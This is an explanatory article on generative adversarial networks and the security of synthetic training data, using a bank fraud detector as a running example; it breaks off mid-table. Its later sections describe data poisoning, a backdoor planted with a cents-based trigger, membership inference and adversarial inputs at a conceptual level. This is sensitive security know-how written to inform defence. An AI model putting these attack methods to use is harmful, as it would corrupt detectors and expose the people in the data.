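# Generative adversarial networks and the security of synthetic training data

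## How a generative adversarial network works and why its output is used for training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that engineers train against each other until one of them, the generator, produces data resembling a real dataset. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method on small images of digits, faces and everyday objects. Other researchers have since extended it to medical scans and to tables of patients, customers or card payments. Engineers often use the output as synthetic data to train a second model, called the downstream model, such as a fraud detector or a diagnostic aid. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between the two networks and implies no attacker, although attackers can use the same technique to construct inputs that make a trained model err.

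Most of the security questions about synthetic data trace back to what the generator's training measures and what it overlooks.

### One round of training

A classifier is a program that takes an item, such as a photograph or a bank transaction, and returns a label or the probability of a label. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its loss is a single number that measures how badly it does on a batch of examples. Training computes how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient), moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

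The discriminator in a GAN is a classifier that takes an item $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The generator takes a list of random numbers, called a latent vector $z$, and returns an item $G(z)$. The generator never receives a real item. It learns about the real data only from the gradient passed back through the discriminator, which indicates how to change each pixel or column of $G(z)$ to raise $D(G(z))$.

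One round, in the procedure of Goodfellow and colleagues, goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of latent vectors, turn them into generated items, and draw an equally large batch of real items.
2. Hold the generator fixed. Adjust the discriminator to raise the average of $\log D(x)$ over the real items plus the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ over the generated ones.
3. Draw fresh latent vectors and hold the discriminator fixed. Adjust the generator to lower the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$.

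The discriminator may get several updates for each update of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, the option that needs the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would take far too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit, meaning it would fit the quirks of its particular examples.

### What the game minimises

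Both kinds of update act on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $p_{\text{data}}$ for the distribution of the real data and $p_z$ for that of the latent vectors. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generated items. For a fixed generator, each possible item $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the total, and the discriminator can choose its output for each $x$ separately. An expression of the form $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ has slope $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. So the best discriminator is

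$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

The best discriminator's output measures how common an item is in the real data relative to the generated data. The output is one half when the item is equally common in both.

Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ shows what the generator is up against. Let $m$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^*$ equals half of $p_{\text{data}}/m$, and $1 - D^*$ equals half of $p_g/m$. The two halves contribute $-\log 2$ each, and what remains is a pair of Kullback-Leibler divergences (the KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities):

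$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of those two KL terms. It is zero only when the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$. The generator therefore minimises the JSD when the discriminator is ideal, and the game's value reaches its minimum of $-\log 4$, about $-1.386$, when the generator copies the real distribution perfectly.

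For example, suppose a real dataset contains only two kinds of item, in shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the generator so far produces the two kinds equally often.

| Kind | Real share | Generated share | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7/1.2 = 0.583 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 |

The value of the game is $0.7\log 0.583 + 0.3\log 0.375 + 0.5\log 0.417 + 0.5\log 0.625$, or about $-1.344$. This is 0.042 above the equilibrium value, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.021. The discriminator rates A higher than B, so the generator can lower its loss by producing A more often, which brings its output closer to the real data.

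The proof that this process reaches the real distribution relies on the idealized assumptions that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training adjusts the distribution $p_g$ directly. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a network that can express only some distributions. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) adds that most routes to the equilibrium do not reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each step, so the divergence is a poor guide to the path training takes, even though it describes where training should end up.

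### Why training is unstable and how modes disappear

Ordinary training minimizes a fixed loss function. In a GAN, according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), each network's loss also depends on the other network's parameters, which only that other network's updates can change, so every update to one network changes the function the other is trained to minimize.

The two-kind example shows how badly this can go. If the discriminator is frozen at 0.583 for A and 0.375 for B, the generator reaches its lowest loss by producing only A. When the discriminator is then retrained, its new optimum is 0.412 for A and 1 for B, so the generator's best reply is to produce only B, and the cycle can repeat forever. The generator's first switch also moves it further from the real data. With the discriminator at its new optimum, the value of the game is $-1.152$, up from $-1.344$.

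This is a small example of mode collapse, a failure in which the generator produces only some of the modes, or clusters of similar items, in the data. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) explain in *Wasserstein GAN* that, for a fixed discriminator, the best generator places all its output on the points that the discriminator scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned about mode collapse in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and advised against updating the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Alternating small updates to the two networks helps because the discriminator's scores shift before the generator has moved all its output to one place.

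Small steps do much less for rare items. If the real shares are 0.99 and 0.01 and the generator never produces the rare kind, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0035. That is a sixth of its value in the example above, where the generator covered both kinds but in the wrong proportions. By the measure that the game nominally minimises, a generator that omits every fraudulent transaction can therefore score better than one that includes them too often. A model fitted by maximum likelihood, the older approach, instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$, which is infinite whenever the generator gives zero probability to something real. Arjovsky and Bottou discuss this asymmetry in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). The older approach barely penalises unrealistic output, which is one conjectured reason why GAN images look sharper.

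The opposite failure occurs when the discriminator is too good. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image can only reach a thin region of at most 100 dimensions within a space of 4,096. Real images also seem to occupy a thin region of that space. Two such regions hardly ever coincide, so a perfect discriminator exists even when the generated images look excellent. Its output is flat around every generated image, so it has no gradient there. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if a discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of this perfect one in both values and slopes, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. They also trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached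 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples were remarkably good.

That leaves an awkward balance. A weak discriminator lets modes vanish, while a strong one can stop the generator from learning.

### Changes to the loss

Goodfellow and colleagues themselves proposed the first fix, which is to have the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. This keeps the same equilibrium but greatly changes the gradients. If the discriminator computes $D$ by using the logistic function to map a raw score to a value between 0 and 1, the gradient with respect to that score has size $D$ under the original loss and $1 - D$ under the replacement. For an obvious fake with $D = 0.01$, the gradient is therefore 0.99 instead of 0.01, which is why the replacement is called the non-saturating loss. Arjovsky and Bottou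 object that updates still deteriorate and training becomes very unstable as the discriminator improves. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* defends the method by arguing that this gradient does not vanish even when the discriminator is optimal, so problems with the Jensen-Shannon divergence need not carry over to GANs as trained in practice.

Arjovsky and colleagues went further and replaced the divergence. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least total work, mass times distance, needed to move one onto the other. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives a minimal example: if all the real data sits at 0 and all the generated data at 10, the distance is 10. Shift the generated data to 5 and the distance falls to 5, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ throughout, because the two still do not overlap. The generator now has a slope to follow.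 A network can estimate the distance through an equivalent formula:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The function $f$ takes over from the discriminator and goes by the name of critic. It returns any number, not a probability, under the condition (a Lipschitz constraint) that its output never changes faster than its input moves. Enforcing the condition is the hard part. Arjovsky and colleagues clamped every weight of the critic between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, and called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), by Gulrajani and colleagues, replaced the clamp with a gradient penalty. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) writes out the resulting loss for the critic, which in terms of $f$ is

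$$\text{loss}(f) = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[(\|\nabla f(u)\| - 1)^2\big] - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f(G(z))]\Big)$$

where the bracket on the right is the critic's estimate of the distance, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the points $u$ lie on straight lines between real and generated items. The penalty pulls the critic's slope towards 1 at those points, since an optimal critic has slope 1 there. Clamping had pushed the critic towards overly simple functions.

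Arjovsky and colleagues argued that mode collapse is impossible if the critic is trained to its optimum, but in practice critics are not trained that far. Theirs got five updates for each update of the generator. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) list results on StackedMNIST, a test with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, produces 99 of them, StyleGAN2, for years a standard generator of faces, produces 940, and the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty produces 959.

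Huang and colleagues' own model, R3GAN, produces all 1,000 kinds. In the classic game, one boundary between "real" and "generated" may be enough, and the generator can succeed by moving all its output just across that boundary at a convenient spot. R3GAN uses an older idea, the relativistic loss, which scores each generated item against a paired real item. This keeps a boundary near every real item, including those in neglected modes. The relativistic loss does not converge by itself, so R3GAN adds penalties that push the discriminator's slope towards zero on both real and generated data. In a smaller version of the test, models with both penalties produced 693 kinds with the classic loss and 1,000 with the relativistic loss. Training with only the real-data penalty broke down under either loss. All the kinds in this test are equally common, so a perfect score is little evidence of how well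 the model would reproduce a class that makes up 1% of a table.

Conditioning on a label is another way to reduce mode collapse. The generator receives the desired class along with the latent vector. In the original version, from *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), the discriminator also receives the label. In a later variant, the auxiliary classifier GAN, the discriminator predicts the label as well as whether the item is real. Both versions let the user request a given number of items from each class, and training penalizes the generator when its output doesn't match the requested class. The generator can still collapse within a class, for example by producing a hundred near-copies of one fraudulent payment.

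### CTGAN: adapting the method to tables

Tables are harder for a GAN than their small size suggests because a row mixes numbers with categories, a numeric column often has several peaks, and one category can be far more common than the rest. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*, found several peaks in 57 of the 123 numeric columns in their eight real datasets. In 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns, one value filled more than 90% of the rows. The second count somewhat overstates how common this imbalance is in tables, since 928 of the 1,048 columns are black-or-white pixels from two sets of handwritten digits. Their model, CTGAN, handles the peaks and the imbalance separately.

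For a numeric column, CTGAN fits a mixture of bell curves and picks for each value one of the curves it could plausibly have come from. It stores a value $c$ assigned to a curve with centre $\eta$ and standard deviation $\phi$ as a marker for that curve plus the number $(c - \eta)/4\phi$, which gives the value's position within the curve. The generator then has to produce a choice of curve and a small offset, which is much easier than matching several separate peaks with a single output.

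For categories, CTGAN uses conditioning. Each training step picks one categorical column at random, then one value in that column, with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the value's frequency. Suppose that a table holds 9,900 legitimate payments and 100 fraudulent ones. Random sampling would show the networks a fraud one time in a hundred; with logarithms ($\log 9900 \approx 9.2$ and $\log 100 \approx 4.6$) the fraud value comes up one time in three. The generator must produce a row with the chosen value, and an extra term in its loss penalises any other. The critic compares that row with real rows that share the value. Afterwards, sampling the values at their true frequencies restores the original proportions:

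$$P(\text{row}) = \sum_k P_G(\text{row} \mid \text{value } k)\, P(\text{value } k)$$

CTGAN also uses the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty. Its critic scores ten rows at a time, which makes it easier to detect when the rows are nearly identical.

Xu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured how each removal affected classifiers trained on the output. Scaling numeric columns in the ordinary way lowered performance by 25.7 percentage points. Dropping the logarithmic sampling lowered it by 17.8 points on average, and on the credit-card fraud data the F1 score fell to zero. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms, so zero means that a detector trained on that synthetic table caught no fraud. Removing the grouping into tens improved performance by 1.75 points, so that safeguard seems to contribute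 little with a Wasserstein loss.

Classifiers trained on real rows scored an average F1 of 0.743 on held-out real rows, while those trained on CTGAN's rows scored only 0.469. That was still well above the best earlier GAN for tables (0.162) and the better of two classical statistical models (0.382). For comparison, Xu and colleagues also adapted to tables a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct rows. It scored higher than CTGAN, at 0.519. They argue in the GAN's favor that its generator never receives the real rows, which makes mathematical privacy guarantees easier to add.

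### Why train on generated data at all

Given that gap, anyone with enough usable real data should train on it. People turn to generated data when they don't have enough.

Sometimes real records exist but cannot be shared. Hospitals hold patient histories that outside researchers are not allowed to see, and GANs for health records appeared early for this reason. The researchers receive a synthetic table in place of the real one, and the relevant comparison for them is with having no data. Testing is needed to establish whether the synthetic table protects the people in the original.

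In other cases an important class, such as fraud, is rare. A conditional generator can supply as many extra examples of that class as a trainer wants, a use that Xu and colleagues suggest. Sometimes all the data is scarce, typically because labelling requires an expert's time. Both uses add synthetic items to real ones, and it is fair to ask where any new information would come from, since the generator learns only from the same small dataset. The best available answer is that, by interpolating between examples, the generator produces more realistic variation than rotating or cropping images does, and so discourages the downstream model from memorising. Whether this works has to be tested empirically, and it can fail.

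In an early medical study, training on GAN output appeared to help. Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018), in *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, used CT images of 182 liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases and 65 haemangiomas, which are benign tumours. They divided the lesions into three parts by patient, then trained on two parts and tested on the third, in rotation. With the original images alone, their classifier got 57% right. Adding rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies raised this to 78.6%, but accuracy stopped improving after about 5,000 copies per part. They then trained a separate GAN for each kind of lesion, using the same division of the data, and added 3,000 generated images to the originals and copies, which raised accuracy to 85.7%.

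The classifier labelled 156 lesions correctly, up from 143. Most of the gain came from distinguishing metastases from haemangiomas, which matters clinically. The classifier mistook 10 metastases for haemangiomas, down from 18. Two radiologists who judged whether single images were real or generated were right 62.5% and 58.6% of the time. Conditioning did not help here, as using one GAN for all three kinds of lesion, with the type as a label, gave an accuracy of 81.3%.

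The study's design carefully keeps patients apart, but its choice of settings is a weakness. Frid-Adar and colleagues tried six quantities of synthetic images and reported the best result. They describe no separate validation set for choosing the quantity, so part of the gain may come from selecting a result that was high by chance. With 182 lesions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The study is reasonable evidence that GAN images can help when simpler methods stop improving accuracy, but weak evidence for a gain of seven points.

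### GANs and diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

The main alternative to GANs is now the diffusion model, which starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an item remains. It avoids much of the instability of GANs because it doesn't train two networks against each other.

For images, the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) rates recent diffusion models as more effective than GANs. Huang and colleagues dispute that GANs have reached their limit and blame outdated network designs. Their R3GAN compares well on the usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures the difference between the statistics of generated and real images, as a pretrained image classifier represents them, so lower is better.

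| Image set | R3GAN, one network pass | Best diffusion score that Huang and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 2.39 (79 passes) |
| Faces, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 4.98 (200 passes) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 (35 passes) |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 2.87 (1,000 passes) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 2.23 (79 passes) |

A GAN is faster because it generates each image in one pass through the network, while a diffusion model that hasn't been distilled into a faster one needs dozens or hundreds. For training data, recall is a better measure than FID because it is roughly the share of real images that the generated ones cover. R3GAN's recall is 0.59 on ImageNet at 64 × 64, while many diffusion models reach about 0.63. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested the design on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation. A GAN is therefore a defensible choice for small images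 when speed matters, but a user who needs every kind of item represented has some reason to prefer diffusion.

The shift away from GANs is clearer for tables. The same 2025 survey reports that GReaT, which fine-tunes a language model on rows written out as text, beat both CTGAN and the tabular autoencoder on a range of benchmarks. By September 2026, *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) was classing CTGAN as a traditional method, and in October *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (2026) grouped it with earlier work and described diffusion as a competitive approach. *OncoSynth* (2026), which generates data on cancer patients, names the diffusion model TabDiff as the state of the art. All three 2026 papers propose diffusion methods, and their descriptions of CTGAN are weaker evidence than benchmark scores. *OncoSynth* also calls CTGAN widely used, so a reviewer may well find it in an existing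 tabular pipeline. A team that is still choosing would do better to fit CTGAN and a diffusion model to its own table, train the same type of classifier on each output, and compare the classifiers on real rows.

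## Two uses compared: making training data and crafting adversarial inputs

In this field, "adversarial" can refer to the contest inside a GAN or to attacks on machine learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, uses the word in the second sense, for attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. An adversarial example, also in this sense, is an input that someone has altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Adversarial training is a defence against such inputs and does not require a GAN.

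A generator can make training data or craft adversarial inputs. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) treats synthetic datasets and adversarial machine learning as separate applications, although the networks involved can be nearly identical. They differ mainly in the loss. To craft adversarial inputs, an attacker adds a term to the loss that is low when the target model gives the wrong answer.

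| | Making training data | Crafting adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the generator receives | Random numbers, often with a label such as "fraud" | A real input to alter, or random numbers |
| What its loss rewards | Output that the discriminator cannot tell from real data | Output that the target model gets wrong and that still resembles real data or the original input |
| Whether the label stays correct | It should match the item, but only if the generator has learned the class | The true label stays the same while the model's answer becomes wrong |
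| When it acts | Before anyone trains the downstream model | Usually after |
| Who runs it | The data's owner or a supplier | An attacker, or a tester working for the model's owner |
| What it can harm | The downstream model's accuracy, and the privacy of people in the real data | Decisions about the inputs that the attacker submits |

The two uses differ most in their labels. A user who asks a conditional generator for a fraud gets a record labeled "fraud", but the record describes no real event, so no investigator can check the label. In an attack, the true label follows from the facts (the card is stolen), and the attacker wants the model to give a different one.

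### A bank with 100 frauds

Suppose a bank has 10,000 card transactions, of which 100 are fraudulent. A detector that approved everything would be right 99% of the time, and 100 frauds are too few to learn from easily. The bank therefore trains a conditional GAN on these transactions, generates 900 synthetic frauds, and trains its detector on all 10,900 rows. It sets aside other real transactions for testing.

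Fraud now makes up 9.2% of the training rows instead of 1%, and nine out of ten fraud rows are synthetic. What the detector learns about fraud therefore depends heavily on the generator.

Adding synthetic frauds to the training table has a side effect that can be mistaken for tampering. It raises the odds of fraud in the table from 1:99 to 10:99, so a detector that fits these proportions will overstate the odds tenfold on real payments, even if the synthetic frauds are perfect. For example, it gives a payment with a true fraud probability of 5% (odds of 1:19) a score of about 34% (10:19). The bank can divide the detector's odds by ten or choose its alarm threshold using real transactions.

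### Who can read and alter what

*Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical exchange between an owner of real data and a receiver, sometimes with a company that generates the synthetic version. An intruder may also break into the systems of the owner or the company. In the example, the bank is the owner, and the receiver is whoever trains the detector. The receiver could be the bank's own fraud team, which also has the real rows, or an outside firm, which would get only synthetic rows because the bank cannot share the real ones.

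| Party | Can read | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner (the bank) | The real records and the synthetic rows | Real records and their labels, and the synthetic rows before release |
| Generator supplier | The real records, if it trains the generator for the bank; none of them, if it only ships software or a finished generator | The generator's code, parameters and settings, and any rows it delivers |
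| Receiver | The synthetic rows, and the real ones only if it works inside the bank | Its own copy of the data, and the detector |
| Outside attacker | Published data and the detector's decisions; more after a break-in | The payments it makes, some of which may later become training data; more after a break-in |

According to Liu and colleagues, most earlier research assumed that the attacker was the receiver, trying to extract private information from the synthetic rows. They instead study owners and suppliers who deliberately corrupt the data. A bank that had to share data with a competitor might have a motive to do this. Liu and colleagues argue that such tampering is inherently hard to detect because the receiver cannot compare the synthetic table with the real one. That is true for an outside firm with no transactions of its own, but a firm with even a few hundred labelled payments can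 at least test its detector on them, and the bank's own team can compare the 900 rows with the 100 directly.

The parties also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and design, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A supplier that trained the generator has close to white-box knowledge of it, while a card thief usually has only black-box knowledge of the detector.

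### Four attacks on the bank

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. The bank trains two models, so an attacker can poison the real table before the generator learns from it or the combined table before the detector does. The attacker may not need to break in. Suppose a customer makes ten ordinary grocery payments and reports them all as fraud. If the bank believes the reports, ten of its 100 recorded frauds are really ordinary payments. A generator that preserves the proportions will produce 90 more mislabeled rows, raising their share of the table from 0.1% to 0.9%, and the detector may start to block ordinary shopping.

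Vassilev and colleagues report a similar attack on spam filters, in which researchers filled spam with words from legitimate emails until the filters raised too many false alarms. They call this availability poisoning because it makes the model useless to everyone, whereas targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only for a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. Suppose an insider at a bank adds 50 rows to the finished training table for a fraud detector. The rows look like stolen-card payments but have the label "legitimate", and every amount ends in 37 cents. If the detector learns to associate that ending with the label, it will do well on the bank's tests and then approve a stolen-card payment of 412.37. The attacker needs access first to the training data and later to the input.

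A supplier who delivers only rows labelled "fraud" cannot plant this backdoor, but could leave out one kind of fraud, so that the detector has only a few real examples to learn it from. In the delivered table, the omission would look just like mode collapse. A dishonest supplier can also hide a backdoor in the generator itself, with a latent vector as the trigger.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Here the attacker might know the amount, time and merchant of a neighbour's payment and look for a suspiciously close match among the 900 synthetic frauds. The attacker could also study the generator or query the detector. If the attacker correctly inferred that the payment was one of the 100 real frauds, they would learn that the neighbour had been defrauded, or that the bank suspected it. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a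 medical study on a rare disease, where merely learning that someone took part reveals their diagnosis.

An adversarial input targets a detector that is already running, without changing its training data. A thief with a stolen card varies the amount, hour and merchant until a payment goes through. The payment must still work as a theft. Splitting 900 euros into 900 payments of one euro might fool the detector but would hardly be worth the effort. The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a *modified* sample. Bauer and Bindschaedler also cover examples that a generative model makes from scratch, and "adversarial input" here includes both.

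Attackers often craft adversarial inputs without a GAN. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A bank that tests its detector only against sophisticated generators could miss the more likely attacks.

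### How NIST and the EU divide the ground

NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as the bank's detector, from generative AI, which includes GANs. A pipeline that trains a detector on GAN output therefore falls under both halves, and a reviewer who reads only the half on predictive AI will miss part of the discussion of suppliers. Within each half, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The main goals are to break availability, integrity (making the model produce the answers the attacker wants) or privacy. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, bypassing restrictions on what a model may produce, which hardly matters for a generator of card payments.

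Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act covers much of this. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and lists the attacks against which providers must take measures "where appropriate". The wording here is from the European Commission's *Article 15*, which gives the text as it stood before the amendments of July 2026.

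| Attack on the bank | Stage and goal according to Vassilev and colleagues | Term in Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training; availability or integrity | Data poisoning; model poisoning if it targets pre-trained components |
| Backdoor | Planted in training, used after deployment; integrity | No separate term, but poisoning covers the usual ways of planting one |
| Membership inference | Deployment; privacy | Confidentiality attacks |
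| Adversarial input | Deployment; integrity (called evasion) | Adversarial examples or model evasion |

Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that no attacker caused, so their taxonomy does not cover a generator that leaves out one kind of fraud because of ordinary mode collapse. But other paragraphs of Article 15 would presumably apply if the collapse made a high-risk system inaccurate, because they require appropriate accuracy and as much resilience to errors and faults as possible.

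The Act is harder to apply to insiders. A supplier with a contract and lawful access to the bank's records is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". However, the list of attacks in the same paragraph doesn't specify who the attacker must be, and its phrase "pre-trained components used in training" could plausibly cover a generator that the bank bought. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

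None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case report in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law regulates.

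Article 15 may not apply to the bank's detector. The Act as adopted in 2024 classes credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. That exception would not cover a credit-scoring model trained on synthetic customers. For the current wording, a provider can start with Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the Act.

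### Is synthetic data any riskier than collected data?

None of the four attacks requires synthetic data. Attackers have poisoned collected data in practice. Vassilev and colleagues recount that spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt the training of Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify it. Membership inference works against models trained on real records, and thieves can try to evade any detector.

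Collected data even has one disadvantage compared with synthetic data. The attackers in these cases relied on developers to keep updating the models with new input. If the bank makes a synthetic table once, from a snapshot it has checked, attackers can't use this method until the bank retrains the generator.

Still, the generator is one more component that an attacker can compromise, with its own code, settings and parameters. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, including control of the random number generator, which a GAN uses for every row it makes.

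The generator also adds a copy of information about real people, because its parameters depend on the bank's 10,000 records. Some synthetic rows may closely resemble particular records, so the bank now has to guard the generator and the synthetic rows as well as the original table. The synthetic rows are also harder to check than the real ones, because there is no cardholder for an investigator to phone about a suspicious payment.

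In exchange, someone who steals the synthetic rows normally learns much less about any individual than someone who steals the real table. *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*, a United Nations University policy brief (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023), lists privacy among the benefits of synthetic data, along with lower cost and relief from data scarcity. But the brief is inconsistent about privacy: it states that synthetic data contains no personally identifiable information, yet calls re-identification "a real risk", especially if the owner also publishes the source data or the generator overfits. It is safer to plan for re-identification. The brief itself recommends preferring real data where possible.

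The value of the exchange depends mainly on whether the synthetic rows replace the real ones. An outside firm that receives only synthetic rows never holds the bank's records, and this privacy gain can be weighed against the risk of the extra component. The bank's own team gains no privacy, because its detector still trains on all 10,000 real transactions. The team keeps all the risks of the real data, adds those of the generator, and can gain only a better detector. The added risk is modest if the team trains the GAN itself with code it trusts, and considerably larger if it downloads a finished generator from a stranger. The generator therefore does make a difference, although the sceptic is right about the kinds of attack.

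### Where one use serves the other

Adversarial training uses crafted inputs as training data. The bank takes known frauds, alters them until its detector classifies them as legitimate, adds them to the training table with the correct label, "fraud", and retrains the detector. A generator built for attacks, such as AdvGAN, can supply the altered versions. Vassilev and colleagues note that training on stronger attacks produces a more resilient model, but the method takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

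An attacker can also use a generator to poison training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a generative model adds noise to training items, without changing their labels, so that a model trained on them performs badly. The generator produces training data, as in the first use, but its loss rewards wrong answers, as in the second.

Synthetic training data can also help someone craft adversarial inputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thief with a few stolen cards couldn't make even a hundred, because the bank would block the cards first. But a thief with a copy of the synthetic table can train a substitute detector on it, craft payments that fool the substitute, and try only the best of them on the bank. Inputs that fool one model often fool another, apparently because models trained for the same task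 learn similar boundaries between classes. Before releasing the table, the bank can try the same attack by training a substitute on the synthetic rows, crafting frauds against it, and counting how many the real detector approves.

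## Checking that the synthetic data covers what the model must learn

A detector can learn only the kinds of fraud in its training table. Suppose the bank's 100 recorded frauds fall into five kinds, but because of mode collapse the generator reproduces only the two most common. A detector trained only on this synthetic data would not learn the other three.

| Kind of fraud | Real frauds | Synthetic frauds | Share of all 1,000 fraud rows |
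|---|---|---|---|
| Online electronics | 50 | 563 | 61.3% |
| Fuel | 30 | 337 | 36.7% |
| Gift cards | 12 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Hotel bookings | 5 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Charity donations | 3 | 0 | 0.3% |

The synthetic frauds include none of the last three kinds, which make up 20% of real fraud. An outside firm that receives only synthetic frauds would therefore train its detector without examples of those kinds.

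The bank's own detector still has the 20 real examples, but the synthetic rows distort its scores. There are now about 12 times as many electronics and fuel frauds as before, but no more of the other kinds. If the bank divides the detector's odds by ten to correct for the added frauds, the odds for gift cards are ten times too low. A gift-card payment with an even chance of being fraud gets a score of only 9%. Changing the alarm threshold doesn't fix this, because the same threshold applies to every kind of payment.

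Thieves can find the gap without knowing that the bank uses a GAN, because they try many kinds of purchase and repeat the ones that go through. Suppose the detector catches 90% of electronics and fuel fraud and 10% of the rest. Last year the other kinds made up 20% of fraud, and on that mix the detector catches 74% of all fraud. If thieves change their behavior so that the other kinds make up half of all fraud, it catches 50%, even though nobody has tampered with the data or the detector.

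### Train on synthetic, test on real

The usual first check is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. The bank sets aside some real payments before it trains the generator. It then trains one detector on the synthetic table and another of the same type on the real one, and compares the two on the payments it set aside. A bank that plans to mix real and synthetic rows should compare the mixture with the real rows alone. The reverse test, training on real data and testing on synthetic, can't reveal a missing kind of fraud, because a collapsed generator produces only common frauds, which a detector trained on real rows recognises easily.

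The main weakness of the check is averaging. These invented results for 100 real test frauds show how a gain can hide a loss:

| Detector trained on | Electronics and fuel frauds caught (of 80) | Other frauds caught (of 20) | Total caught |
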